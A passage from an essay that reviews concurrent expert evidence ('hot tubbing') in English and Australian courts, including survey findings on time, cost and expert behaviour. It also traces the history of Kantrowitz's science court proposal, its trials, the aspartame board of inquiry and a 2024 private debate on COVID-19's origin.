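England amended its rule after the Civil Justice Council's study. HSF Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017) explains that the amended rule uses "concurrent" only for the discussion among the experts, whereas the Council had used it for back-to-back evidence too. The current rule describes back-to-back evidence separately, as evidence given "on an issue-by-issue basis".

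The wording on counsel's role has also changed. The 2013 rule stated that a full cross-examination was generally "neither necessary nor appropriate". The Council proposed keeping that sentence, but the current rule omits it. Under the current rule, the judge "will" invite counsel to ask questions, which should test an expert's view, clarify it or cover something the judge missed. This is an improvement, because a judge who has just led the questioning is badly placed to decide that no more questions are needed. The judge can still modify the procedure to suit the case. The rule doesn't include the Council's proposed provision for teach-ins.

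The Federal Court of Australia decides case by case whether to use concurrent evidence, and its *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) includes guidelines on it. By contrast, the Supreme Court of New South Wales requires experts in personal injury claims to testify concurrently unless there is a single expert or the court allows another arrangement. According to McClellan, the court adopted this presumption because it was concerned about the cost and delay that large numbers of experts cause. The parties have 14 days after filing the expert reports to agree on the issues for discussion, and must return to court if they can't.

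Hearing experts together is more difficult in criminal trials. New South Wales judges have done it with the parties' consent, including in a dangerous-driving trial without a jury, where the experts disagreed about a vehicle's speed. Rares doubts that a court could order an unwilling defendant in a jury trial to call an expert during the prosecution's case. Normally, a defendant can hear all of the prosecution's evidence before deciding whether to call any.

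## What is known about the effects of hearing experts together

In a 2011 lecture, Jackson claimed that concurrent evidence takes less time, lets experts testify more easily and sometimes more impartially, helps judges understand complicated evidence better, and saves the parties money. The main evaluations tested these claims by asking judges, lawyers and experts for their impressions. Those impressions are more useful for assessing hearing time, which participants can see for themselves, than for assessing whether the judge reached the right answer.

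### Who took part in the evaluations

The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended in 2000 that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set rules for hearing experts as a panel, and the tribunal published an evaluation of its own practice in 2005. Edmond cites that evaluation alongside speeches by judges who favoured the method. A conference paper from the tribunal reports a court's finding that experts "approve of the procedures". Courts can easily collect such reactions, but experts who hope to testify there again have a reason to respond favourably.

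The Manchester pilot had an outside observer, Professor Hazel Genn of University College London, who published an interim report and then an article in 2013. Both parties had to consent, so the pilot excluded anyone who strongly disliked the idea. Judge Waksman, who ran the pilot, wrote a summary that Jackson attached to his 2016 lecture. Judges ordered concurrent evidence for valuers, accountants, engineers and handwriting experts, among others, but most of the cases settled. In those that went to trial, practitioners "usually agreed" that the procedure had saved time and costs without making the trial less fair.

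The largest set of published figures comes from a 2016 Civil Justice Council survey of judges, lawyers and expert witnesses. The Council sent a questionnaire to about 50 judges. Fourteen replied, and only seven of them had ever ordered the procedure. It reached lawyers and expert witnesses through blogs and professional bodies, and received 33 usable replies from lawyers and 51 from expert witnesses. The table shows how many respondents thought that hearing experts together achieved each aim better than other methods. The remaining respondents could not say.

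| Aim | Judges (of 6) | Lawyers (of 32) | Experts (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving hearing time | 6 yes, 0 no | 18 yes, 13 no | 37 yes, 12 no |
| Saving the parties money | 2 yes, 3 no | 9 yes, 17 no | 23 yes, 18 no |
| Improving the quality of the evidence | 5 yes, 1 no | 27 yes, 3 no | 30 yes, 15 no |
| Helping the court decide disputed issues | 6 yes, 0 no | 30 yes, 1 no | 36 yes, 7 no |

The Council reports the judges' answers as percentages, but "100%" here means only six people. If only 60% of all judges who had used the method held a view, all six judges in a random sample would still share it about 5% of the time. These six were also volunteers who had chosen to use the method.

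The lawyers' answers have a different limitation. The survey was meant to examine English litigation, but of the 32 lawyers with experience of the method, 21 had encountered it in arbitration and only four in the courts of England and Wales. Arbitration is a private process in which the parties choose who decides, and they sometimes choose someone with technical training, who is better placed than most judges to lead a discussion among engineers.

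In 2007 and 2008, Edmond spent months watching hearings and conducted more than fifty formal interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court staff in New South Wales. He chose to publish remarks that complicated the judges' favourable account, so they are useful for identifying problems but not for estimating how common those problems are.

### How often courts use the method

Nobody seems to have published a count of the trials in which experts testified together. In 2014, the year after the English rule took effect, Jackson remarked that judges outside Manchester were not using it as widely as intended. In May 2016 he informally surveyed mainly judges and practitioners in construction and technology cases. He doesn't say how many replied, but their answers ranged from regular use to no experience. One circuit judge wrote that joint testimony was "the rule rather than the exception" in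 their court.

Use in Australia is uneven too. Working with the Australian Bar Association, the advisory firm KordaMentha (2021) surveyed barristers, judges, experts and other lawyers. Over 60% had spent more than 15 years in their current role, and about 90% had experience in the superior courts. Yet over 60% had encountered concurrent evidence fewer than ten times. Many opinions about the method, for and against, must therefore rest on only a few hearings.

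### Hearing time

The best evidence is on hearing time. Several English judges have compared the length of a joint session with the time they expected separate testimony to take. In the Google maps case, Mr Justice Roth heard the economists in one day instead of two. In the wind farm case, the joint session took three days instead of five. Another judge told Jackson that each of two pairs of experts in a 15-day building trial took two days, and that separate testimony might have taken at least twice as long. Together with *Re Baby X*, these estimates suggest savings of roughly 40% to 60%.

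Australian estimates of the time saved can be much larger. A Western Australian tribunal heard traffic engineers together in less than a day and thought the usual method would have taken a week or more. In another case there, a hearing that might have lasted two weeks took about a day, but the tribunal had also managed the case closely beforehand, which could account for much of the difference.

In each of these cases, the judge compared the actual hearing with an estimate of how long an ordinary one would have taken. Judges also choose the method for disputes they expect it to shorten, and may remember the successes better than the failures. But the savings are large, and a judge who has sat through many ordinary trials should be able to estimate how long another would take. Even Jim Delany, an Australian barrister who has urged caution about the method, accepts that it saves hearing time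 "without doubt".

A joint session saves time only if it replaces part of the ordinary procedure. Fourteen lawyers told the Council that it saved no time or that they couldn't tell, and five of them also said that the experts had undergone full cross-examination. Fourteen experts gave the same answers about time, and six of them also reported full cross-examination. These courts had added the joint session to the ordinary procedure.

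### Cost

A shorter hearing may not make a case cheaper. Only nine of the 32 lawyers thought the parties had saved money, while 17 thought they had not. Among the experts, 45% thought the parties had saved money and 35% thought they had not, but almost a fifth could not assess it. The lawyers' view probably deserves more weight, because they usually see the whole bill and an expert may see only one fee.

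Hearing experts together moves some of the work out of the courtroom. The Council acknowledges that judges may sometimes spend more time preparing than they save at trial, which shifts the expense to the public and delays other litigants. One expert told Edmond that the court's costs might have fallen but that costs for the expert's own clients had risen by 150%.

Hearing experts together can cost the parties more even when it shortens the hearing. Suppose six experts would each testify for half a day and attend only for their own evidence. The hearing lasts three days, and the parties pay for three days of expert time. If all six testify together for one day, the parties save two days of lawyers' fees but pay for six days of expert time. They still come out ahead if the saving on lawyers exceeds the extra expert fees, unless preparing the joint session uses up the difference.

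Earlier settlement could save far more than a shorter trial would. Waksman mentions a building case that settled soon after the experts had testified, and one judge told the Council that experts agree more readily when they know a joint session is coming. But none of the lawyers surveyed said that the prospect of joint testimony had brought forward a settlement. Most of their cases hadn't settled, so the survey is weak evidence on this point. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow cases from the first procedural order, including those that never reach trial.

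### Whether judges understand more

All six judges and 30 of the 32 lawyers said that hearing experts together helped to resolve disputed issues. Edmond, the method's most thorough critic, agrees that it can improve communication and comprehension, as long as the lawyers can still cross-examine vigorously.

Experts were less impressed than judges. Of the 50 who answered, 31 thought their evidence was more intelligible to the court when given this way, and 15 did not. The experts are best placed to tell whether the judge has understood the science, since a judge who has misunderstood it may feel as well informed as one who hasn't. Some experts may object because they resent being interrupted, but their doubts are a useful correction to the judges' confidence.

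The experts' most specific complaint was that judges left out important questions. The medical expert who had to interrupt to answer two opponents said that some of the judge's questions were clinically irrelevant and others missed the clinical point. A lawyer who had prepared with the expert might have asked the right questions. But another expert found the judge far better informed than the lawyers and thought his or her questions drew out more relevant evidence. Both accounts fit Waksman's warning that the procedure fails unless the judge masters the issues beforehand.

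It is less clear whether the method suits very technical cases. One judge told the Council that it would be "very dangerous" where engineering or medical science was at the cutting edge. Waksman reports that nobody in Manchester rejected the procedure solely because the issues were too complex, but the parties' willingness to try it doesn't show that the judge understood the evidence.

LSJ's *Conferral of experts and concurrent evidence what do experts think*, published by the Law Society of New South Wales, also examines how experts from Western Australia's State Administrative Tribunal view several claimed benefits of joint testimony. One is making better use of the tribunal's own knowledge, a benefit that a generalist judge may not be able to offer.

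### Satisfaction

People who have used the procedure mostly like it. Of the fifteen members of a leading set of construction barristers who answered a poll for Jackson, seven were favourable, three were hostile, four expressed no view on its merits and one had forgotten that it existed. Jackson adds that most of the hostile judges and practitioners he had come across had never used it. He infers that people come to like the procedure by using it. That may be right, but people who expect to dislike a procedure also avoid it.

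In Edmond's interviews, lawyers tended to dislike concurrent evidence, while experts generally favoured it. One solicitor compared it to communism, "good in theory but it doesn't work in practice". Lawyers disliked the uncertainty of rules that varied from judge to judge, and some barristers objected to losing control of the questioning. These barristers may have a professional interest in that control, but cross-examination is also the client's main protection against a bad expert.

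Most of the lawyers in the English survey were not troubled by losing control. When the Council asked whether they had felt inhibited from challenging the experts, eleven answered only "no", two answered only "yes", and others gave longer answers. One worried about trying the tribunal's patience. Nine said only that the court had received no less information than it would have by the ordinary method, and one said that it had received less. These answers are reassuring, though a lawyer can't easily know what an unasked question would have revealed.

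### Do experts become less partisan?

Supporters claim that sitting beside a respected colleague makes an expert more candid. Justice Peter Heerey of the Federal Court of Australia argued that moving experts out of their party's "camp" reduces partisanship. McClellan blamed the adversarial process for making experts feel they belong to a side, and thought it led many of the best to refuse to testify.

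In *Merton and the Hot Tub*, Edmond argues that these claims rest on an idealised picture of scientists. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described norms of science that require scientists to judge claims by impersonal standards, share their findings, set aside personal interests and subject every claim to organised scepticism. Edmond thinks judges treat these norms as a description of how scientists actually behave. He cites a study of NASA scientists from the early 1970s, in which some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and clung to favourite theories against the evidence. If scientists often behave like this in their own laboratories, taking lawyers out of the discussion won't make them disinterested.

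Edmond also doubts that physical closeness changes much. Opposing experts already read each other's reports and often watch each other testify, so a joint session may only seat them a little closer together. Seating them together also won't remove selection bias if parties choose experts who sincerely hold views that help their case. He predicts that lawyers who lose control at the hearing will compensate by picking experienced witnesses who are unlikely to concede anything. That is plausible, but he offers no figures to test it.

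Australian judgments include examples of joint testimony working well and badly. In one planning case, two experts conferred during the hearing, agreed on everything about what the land could support and drew up a plan together. In *Perpetual Trustees v Ford* (2008), the judge wrote that joint testimony had "degenerated" into an "interdisciplinary brawl". In a dispute over football broadcasting rights, an economist still tended to argue her client's case in the presence of other experts.

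The case for hearing experts together doesn't depend on scientists being as virtuous as Merton's norms suggest. An expert who cares only about reputation still has a reason not to say something foolish next to a person who can expose it immediately. Edmond's own interviews support this, because several experts liked joint testimony as a chance to show up incompetent opponents. But others were reluctant to criticise a colleague, and one barrister said that when the experts talked to each other, it was usually to ask for a pencil. The reputational check fails if no expert is willing to challenge another, or if the judge doesn't give them an opening. In the English survey, only 15 of 49 experts said that the judge had invited them to question their opponent directly.

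The Council asked experts whether joint testimony made them more "neutral", and 22 said yes while 21 said no. Justice Peter Garling of New South Wales says, from his experience as a barrister and a judge, that experts who merely argue for their clients have "largely, but not entirely, disappeared". But Australian courts had also introduced codes of conduct for experts and compulsory meetings between them, so even if he is right about the trend, joint testimony may not be the cause.

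### Agreement that hides a dispute

Experts can also agree too easily. Edmond points out that three neurosurgeons who meet in private share professional interests that the patient doesn't. By agreeing on a joint report, they can avoid cross-examination, still collect a substantial fee and perhaps limit their profession's legal liability. The parties will then struggle to find out how the experts reached the compromise or to reopen it.

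One lawyer in the Council's survey thought that joint sessions tend to produce "a middle ground rather than one or other expert prevailing". Compromise suits some questions better than others. Town planners can reasonably meet halfway over the height of a building, because the middle option may be acceptable, but there is no middle option when the question is whether a doctor's mistake caused an injury. In the Australian easement dispute, a figure halfway between those of the two pairs of valuers would be right only if both pairs were wrong by a similar amount.

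Supporters reply that much of the disagreement in ordinary trials is artificial, so removing it is a gain. Waksman says the Manchester procedure helped with experts who would otherwise "pass like ships in the night". This is a good answer where the experts have assumed different facts or answered different questions, but if they have dropped a real dispute for convenience, the judge needs to know why. Experts in English courts must already explain a significant change of opinion in writing, and counsel should be free to test the explanation.

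### The more forceful expert

Many participants worry that the more confident expert wins. One expert described the session to the Council as "Who dominates wins." Another, who had no warning of the joint session and knew the opposing expert, became more vocal while the opposing expert became less so. A lawyer saw an expert defer to a more senior colleague. One barrister Edmond interviewed feared that force of personality would count for more than the logic of the evidence.

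McClellan believes the opposite. In his experience, the tension drops soon after the discussion begins, and shy experts relax and contribute fully. He regards cross-examination as the greater danger, because a skilled advocate can distort a timid expert's evidence. The two views are compatible, since a joint session may protect a nervous expert from a hostile barrister but expose the same expert to a domineering colleague, and the overall effect depends on who takes part.

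Judges can reduce the risk. In Singapore, one judge let experts raise their hands to comment on each other's answers, then asked each expert in turn whether he or she agreed. An expert who took part thought this worked well, although it "certainly advantaged" fluent and well-prepared witnesses. The judge said that questioning the experts side by side had helped him spot those acting as advocates. The Council advised judges to consider, before ordering a joint session, whether the experts are of similar standing and whether they dislike each other.

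An advantage for well-prepared experts may not be a problem, since preparation should make an opinion more reliable. An advantage for fluent experts is more worrying, because if fluency is unrelated to being right, a judge who follows the more fluent of two opposing experts will do no better than chance. Participants' comments show that experts notice when one of them dominates, but none of the surveys measured whether judges decided in favour of the dominant expert.

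Judges may also reward a conciliatory manner. In *Halverson v Dobler* (2006), McClellan had to decide whether a doctor's failure to order a heart test had caused a patient's catastrophic brain injury. He praised the joint sessions and was impressed by a general practitioner who made "reasonable and appropriate concessions". Edmond objects that a willingness to concede doesn't show that an expert's opinion is reliable or supported by the medical literature. Concessions are some evidence of honesty, but an expert whose opinion is correct may have less to concede.

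### Accuracy

None of these evaluations measured whether decisions became more accurate. All six judges said that joint testimony helped them decide, but a procedure could make judges more confident without making their decisions more accurate. The evaluations also couldn't compare a judge's decision with the one the same judge would have reached after hearing the experts separately.

Waksman came close to such a comparison when he took a demonstration to Manchester, London and Birmingham to teach lawyers about the pilot. Two forensic accountants were cross-examined in the traditional way and then gave the same evidence together. Researchers could have turned this into an experiment by showing each version to half the audience, setting a true value for the accounts that only the organisers knew, and asking everyone to estimate it. They could also have made the mistaken accountant the more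 forceful speaker in some versions, to see how much that misled people.

The likely effect on accuracy depends on why the experts disagree. If they have misunderstood each other, as in the Australian dispute about investment risk and the family home, hearing them together should remove a source of error. If they disagree despite understanding each other, the judge still has to choose between them. In *Rezk and Australian Postal Corporation* (2005), the joint session clarified parts of the dispute, but neither medical expert changed his diagnosis, and the tribunal had to decide which to accept.

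## Setting up a science court

Every procedure described so far serves a tribunal deciding a lawsuit. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, was concerned instead with government decisions. Officials often have to decide whether to license a reactor or ban a chemical before scientists agree on its effects. Kantrowitz called these "mixed decisions" because they combine an unsettled scientific question with a moral or political one.

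Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in 1967, first in testimony to Congress and then in the journal *Science*. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), a law professor's history of the idea, his main target was the scientific advisory committee. Committee members often arrived with settled opinions and were not accountable to the public. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to answer the factual part of a mixed decision separately from the rest, to stop anyone from acting as both advocate and judge, and to publish the results. The article attracted little attention. He tried again in 1975, adding cross-examination and a group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging.

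Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had trained in physics and engineering, reached a similar idea on his own in 1973. He had been studying the arguments over nuclear power and fluoridated water, in which experts did not answer each other's arguments. Hundreds of scientists signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power, and hundreds more soon signed one in favour. Mazur wanted the experts to confront each other before scientists who had taken no side. Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* that these judges could say how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but had no special wisdom about how many a society should accept in exchange for electricity.

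### The 1976 design

President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. The task force's interim report appeared in *Science* in August 1976. The court would take an issue that the government had to decide, such as whether to permit a type of reactor, and turn it into factual questions. This was meant to keep the judges from considering what the government should do.

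Each side would have an advocate, called a case manager. The court would invite interested groups to propose cases, then choose among them much as an agency chooses contractors. On an advisory committee, a member with strong views could argue for them while appearing neutral. The task force wanted scientists like that to argue openly and leave the judging to others.

At least three established scientists from fields next to the disputed one would serve as judges. Nobody who had worked on the question or had an evident bias could serve. Kantrowitz thought that scientists from a neighbouring field would have fewer preconceived opinions. The drawback is that they know less about the subject, a difficulty that the national breast implant panel later faced.

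A referee would run the procedure. The task force suggested a scientist, advised by a lawyer, so that the scientific community would keep full responsibility. Before any hearing, the referee would collect each side's factual statements and pass them to the other side to accept or challenge. Mazur considers this the most important addition to the earlier proposals because it produces a list of agreed facts even if the hearing never takes place. The list serves much the same purpose as the joint report in concurrent evidence, but the experts don't have to write it together.

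The two sides would then argue over the challenged statements in public. The task force said each case manager could "cross-examine completely" the other's position, though Field (2000) points out in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* that it isn't clear exactly what this meant. The purpose was to make scientists defend their public claims against people able to see the weaknesses. Kantrowitz wanted it to be a general rule of scientific conduct that any scientist who told the public or officials about facts relevant to policy should be ready to answer questions from expert opponents.

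Finally, the judges would publish a report listing the statements both sides accepted and the judges' opinions on the disputed ones. They would also identify questions that existing knowledge couldn't answer and could suggest research to settle them. The report would have no legal force. "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth," the task force wrote. It hoped only for a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions.

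The ban on policy advice was meant to stop scientists from using their prestige to promote their own values, and politicians from claiming that science had forced an unpopular choice on them. In a 1976 exchange of letters with Hurwitz, Kantrowitz accepted that the court would have to be extremely careful to avoid value-laden statements. If it failed, he wrote, "its influence will be destroyed".

### A promising year, then nothing

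Journalists found Kantrowitz's title for his institution too clumsy. In February 1976 the science writer Daniel Greenberg called it a "science court" in an unfriendly article, and the *New York Times* illustrated the idea with laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Critics soon wrote about a "supreme court" of science. Kantrowitz later said that accepting the name was a mistake, and Mazur thinks the name caused trouble nearly from the start.

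Support for a science court grew quickly. In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its most famous critic there, ended up endorsing a trial run. That autumn both presidential candidates, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, spoke well of the idea. By January 1977, 28 leaders of scientific societies had endorsed an experiment, and the National Science Foundation seemed ready to pay for one. The plan faded after Carter succeeded Ford as president.

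Mazur thought the new White House had other priorities but wasn't hostile. Kantrowitz blamed the politicians' interests. He found that candidates would readily promise a science court, but elected officials didn't want an institution that limited their freedom to state the scientific facts as they liked. This doesn't show why the 1977 plan failed, though officials do sometimes resist scrutiny of technical advice. Field describes how Congress took four days in 1997 to pass a bill exempting committees of the National Academy of Sciences from a law that would have opened their meetings. The 1977 plan also didn't need the president's attention, because the task force had recommended trials at a few regulatory agencies. In late 1977, Miller knew of no agency that had acted on the recommendation (*Regulators and Experts*). Lack of demand seems at least as good an explanation as political resistance.

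Miller, an economist, proposed a smaller change that agencies could make at once. They would keep their ordinary hearings but let experts, instead of lawyers, cross-examine other experts. Of the 22 federal agencies he checked, more than half prohibited this, and only the International Trade Commission used it often. Miller hoped that scientists would be more careful in front of their peers, which is also the main argument for concurrent evidence. He acknowledged that the experts might wander into obscure questions irrelevant to the decision.

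### The Minnesota power line

The only serious attempt to convene a science court over an ongoing public dispute came in Minnesota. Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage direct-current line across farmland in the west of the state, and the opposition included violence and destruction of property. In early 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court. A preliminary grant paid for a mediator, who tried to get the utilities and the opponents to agree on a procedure.

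The court still hadn't met in the spring of 1978, when Perpich gave up on it, according to a 1978 report in *Physics Today*. In a December 1977 newsletter in the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* collection, opponents of the line called for both a science court and a halt to construction. That combination may explain some of the difficulty of setting up the court, since a halt would have given the opponents much of what they wanted before anyone had heard the evidence.

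Barry Casper, a physicist who opposed the science court idea, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed protesting farmers. They concluded that health and safety were not the farmers' main reasons for protesting, while others maintained that these were by far the main issues. Casper was not a detached observer. He later ran for lieutenant governor on a campaign built around the power line, and he and his running mate won 20% of the primary vote. But his claim matters because a farmer who objects to losing land against his will has no reason to accept the line just because a panel finds its electric fields harmless.

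Kantrowitz replied that Minnesota had not tested the procedure, since nobody had carried it out. His supporters blamed the timing, as the dispute was already far advanced. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, reviewed the literature and the Minnesota case and concluded that a science court could help when scientists disagreed among themselves over a narrow regulatory question, but not once the controversy had reached the public. If that is right, a science court is least likely to work on the kind of dispute that leads people to propose one.

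Kantrowitz described two cases that went better. He said the threat of a science court had brought doctors together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their recommendation. Judges use a similar tactic when they mention appointing an expert to make the parties' experts more reasonable. Kantrowitz also said the federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. It is hard to know what either example proves, because Kantrowitz was the idea's chief promoter and professional societies change their advice for many reasons.

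### What the small trials did

Mazur tested the first stage of the procedure on a similar dispute over power lines in New York State. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes how he refereed between two scientists, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who thought the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous, and four experts who did not. The two sides had appeared in the same hearings for three years with almost no direct contact.

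Marino and Becker first claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that effects from the lines were likely, and that nobody could show these effects to be harmless. Most of the other experts called the list vague and untestable. "Biological effects" covers almost anything, and refuting a claim that something can happen requires proof that it never does. Mazur and colleagues give the example of someone who claims that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. Defenders of apple juice could look for one illness after another without finding any, but a science court still couldn't reject the claim outright, and the public might begin to doubt that apple juice is safe.

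Mazur sent the criticisms back, and Marino and Becker rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to a line of a specified design would differ from an unexposed group in growth, signs of biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. For each, they named measurements such as height, blood pressure or reaction time. An ordinary study could test these claims. Two opponents now found them specific enough to deny. A third still wanted the list to specify the exact field strength and a complete set of measurements, so that nobody could add a new one whenever the old ones showed no difference.

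The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent thought weak fields could not have biological effects, but he told Mazur that he did not think this. Lawyers and judges who use joint reports describe similar experiences. The New York scientists needed only a correspondent to pass on their letters.

At that point the experts who thought the lines safe refused to continue. One called the adversary approach "anti-science", and another worried that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. In his 1993 account, Mazur wrote that he stopped because he had already shown that the factual issues could be isolated. Both accounts may be true, but the earlier one better explains why full science courts are so hard to arrange.

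Kantrowitz ran several hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the chemicals that leaked from a waste dump at Love Canal, New York, and on the missile defence system known as "Star Wars". They followed no formal court procedure. Participants behaved as they would in a university seminar, and policy arguments were not allowed. Mazur says that few factual disagreements remained at the end of the trials, and that these could not have been resolved with the available evidence, usually because the necessary data didn't exist. He concludes that the procedures worked well and that audiences learned from them. The two men who reported these successes were also the proposal's main promoters, and none of the trials led to a binding decision.

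In The Scientist's *Science Court*, the geographer Robert Kates recalls taking part in another trial science court, which the Federation of American Scientists organised to inform the World Bank about a policy on global warming. He had thought Kantrowitz's idea worth trying, but the "litigious, adversarial nature" of the exercise discouraged him.

### Can anyone separate the facts from the policy?

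Casper argued in 1976 that choosing which factual questions matter is a political act. A court that studies only the cancer risk of a power line, for example, treats the farmers' land rights as outside its remit. Mazur calls the general complaint a "red herring", because in his trials it was always possible to ask a factual question, such as whether the Love Canal chemicals had made neighbours ill, without asking what to do about it. People can usually write such questions, but that doesn't answer Casper, whose concern was who decides which ones an official body will examine. Letting both sides propose questions would help, though the court would still have to leave out those that have no factual answer.

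The philosopher Cranor (1993) raises a more technical objection in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, which focuses on chemicals that may cause cancer. Scientists conventionally treat a result as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This protects research against false positives, but someone who wants to protect public health may worry more about false negatives, meaning dangerous substances that pass as safe.

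Suppose a group of workers would normally develop 10 cancers over some period, and a study of workers exposed to a chemical finds 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, so the finding is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. If the chemical really raises the expected number from 10 to 15, a study of this size has only about a 43% chance of finding a significant result at the 5% level. A judge who announces that the evidence shows "no effect" is therefore accepting a large risk of missing a real effect, perhaps without noticing.

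Mazur and colleagues make nearly the same point about a result that just misses the 5% threshold. They would remove only the blatant value judgments and leave those that all sides share or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision. In the example of the workers, the choice of threshold isn't subtle, because it decides whether the chemical looks dangerous.

Judges can avoid most of the problem by reporting the numbers and what follows from each assumption, and leaving the choice of threshold to the officials. Cranor doubts this would work. He expects that opposing scientists might agree only on the number of tumours in laboratory animals, and that few people outside the field would understand a report free of all policy assumptions. This seems too pessimistic, since a plain statement that a study found 15 cancers where 10 were expected, and could easily have missed an increase of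 that size, is both neutral and readable. His argument is much stronger for estimates of human risk at low doses, which are extrapolated from animals given high doses. The range of defensible answers may then be too wide to help anyone.

### Lawyers' methods and official truth

Many scientists disliked the court's adversarial form. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, thought adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth about science, because its virtues are fairness and neutrality. Others feared that advocates would care more about winning than about the truth. Field, who was sympathetic to the idea of a science court, doubted that watching a witness's manner helps anyone choose between scientific claims. He also recalled a federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts. The hearing used trial-like procedures, lasted more than ten years and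 produced over 7,700 pages of transcript.

Kantrowitz replied that scientific advisers already argued for their preferred policies, and that opponents who could question them would expose this advocacy. The university hearings suggest that a science court could keep the opposing sides and do without most of the courtroom ritual. But cross-examination would still depend on well-matched opponents, as in an ordinary trial. A neutral panel that reads the evidence itself might notice mistakes that neither side mentions.

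Critics also worried about who would judge. In 1978 Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the plan, because anyone competent to understand a dispute has probably already formed a view of it. Recruiting judges from neighbouring fields is a reasonable answer, and the national implant panel later showed that it can work, though the search for members was slow.

The most emotional objection was that an official body would dictate scientific truth. The biologist Barry Commoner called the proposal an attempt to "reintroduce authoritarianism in science", and others brought up Galileo's trial and Orwell's *1984*. Milder versions of the objection were that the public would ignore the court's caveats, little-known scientists would hesitate to contradict its findings, and researchers with minority views would lose funding.

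The task force had tried to prevent this by giving the report no legal force and requiring the judges to admit what they didn't know. Yet supporters hoped that people would listen. Mazur and colleagues imagine a science court finding real grounds to doubt the safety of fluoridated water, and expect that previously uninvolved people would then join the opposition. A finding with that much influence could do a lot of damage if it were wrong. Protection against this depends on how easily opponents can reopen a question when new evidence appears, which the plan covered in less detail than the hearing itself.

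Mazur eventually decided to drop the judges. He argues that if the questions still in dispute always turn out to be unanswerable, a panel would only say so, and the useful part is finished once a referee has helped both sides list what they accept and dispute. Dropping the judges would also remove any body that looked authoritarian.

The evidence for such a large change is thin, since it comes from a handful of university exercises. The implant panels did reach conclusions on most of what their judges asked. Even when the evidence in a dispute is inadequate, an advocate who has spent years claiming otherwise may not admit it. Field similarly argues that a third party with the power to declare the facts inadequate may be critical, because people who benefit from the status quo seldom bargain until they might lose.

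### Making both sides attend

In every trial Mazur knew of, the side that was losing the political fight wanted to take part and the side that was winning had to be coaxed. He compares this with a lawyer's advice that the owner of a doubtful patent should avoid an expert arbitrator, who will see exactly how weak it is, and take a chance with an inexperienced judge. This is a serious problem for a voluntary science court, because a party with a poor case has good reason to prefer a tribunal that doesn't understand it.

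Several lawyers have proposed solving this by giving scientific judges compulsory powers. In 1981 William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg suggested juries of college-educated people, or expert tribunals without a jury, for complex federal cases. Later in the decade Troyen Brennan proposed a panel for disputes over hazardous substances. Jurs went further, proposing that Congress create a national Court of Scientific Jurisdiction for the most complex scientific cases. A defendant couldn't decline to appear before this court, but it would decide who wins as well as what the facts are, giving up the separation that Kantrowitz considered essential. None of these proposals received nearly as much attention as the science court.

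### The aspartame board of inquiry

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came close to holding a science court in 1980. It had approved the sweetener aspartame in 1974, then suspended the approval after objections from John Olney, a neuroscientist, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer. The dispute went to a public board of inquiry instead of a trial-like hearing. The board's three scientists heard the manufacturer, the objectors and the agency's own staff over three days.

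The board found that aspartame did not increase the risk of brain damage at the expected levels of consumption. But it decided that experiments on rats had not ruled out a risk of brain tumours, and it recommended withholding approval until more tests were done. In July 1981 the head of the FDA, Arthur Hayes, overruled the board and approved aspartame for dry foods. He disagreed with the board about how many brain tumours such rats normally develop, and he relied partly on a Japanese study that the board had not seen.

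Like the science court, the board had scientists as judges and held a public hearing. However, the FDA also asked it whether aspartame should be on the market, a question Kantrowitz's rules would have forbidden. The law required the manufacturer to show that the additive was safe, so a finding that the evidence was inconclusive led almost automatically to a recommendation against approval. A science court would have reported that the rat studies neither established nor excluded a risk, and left the agency to apply the legal standard.

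Hayes published his reasons, and a newer study is a proper ground for changing a scientific conclusion, though his decision can look like an official rewriting science to suit a policy. The episode is better read as an argument for letting a board reopen its own findings, since the same three scientists could have considered the Japanese study themselves.

### A private wager on the origin of COVID-19

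In 2024 Saar Wilf and Peter Miller held a privately organised hearing on the origin of COVID-19. Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim, a project that estimates probabilities for disputed claims. Rootclaim estimated the probability that the virus came from a laboratory at about nine in ten. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on a debate about the question. Miller, who had studied the subject as an amateur, accepted and argued that people had caught the virus from animals at a market in Wuhan.

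The two sides agreed on two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician. The sides argued for about fifteen hours over three recorded video sessions, mostly about the first known cases and the genetics of the virus. The judges could ask questions and read written material. Both decided for Miller, and each explained the decision separately, as the Oregon implant advisors had done in their reports.

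Wilf did not accept that the debate had proved him wrong. He argued that the judges had combined the probabilities incorrectly, and that a long live debate favoured an opponent who could recall a huge number of details on the spot. The second complaint is a fair criticism of the format, though it would be more convincing if he had raised it before losing. Written exchanges with time to check each claim would reduce that advantage. The first complaint is harder to confirm or dismiss, because multiplying many uncertain pieces of evidence can produce extreme odds if some of them aren't independent.

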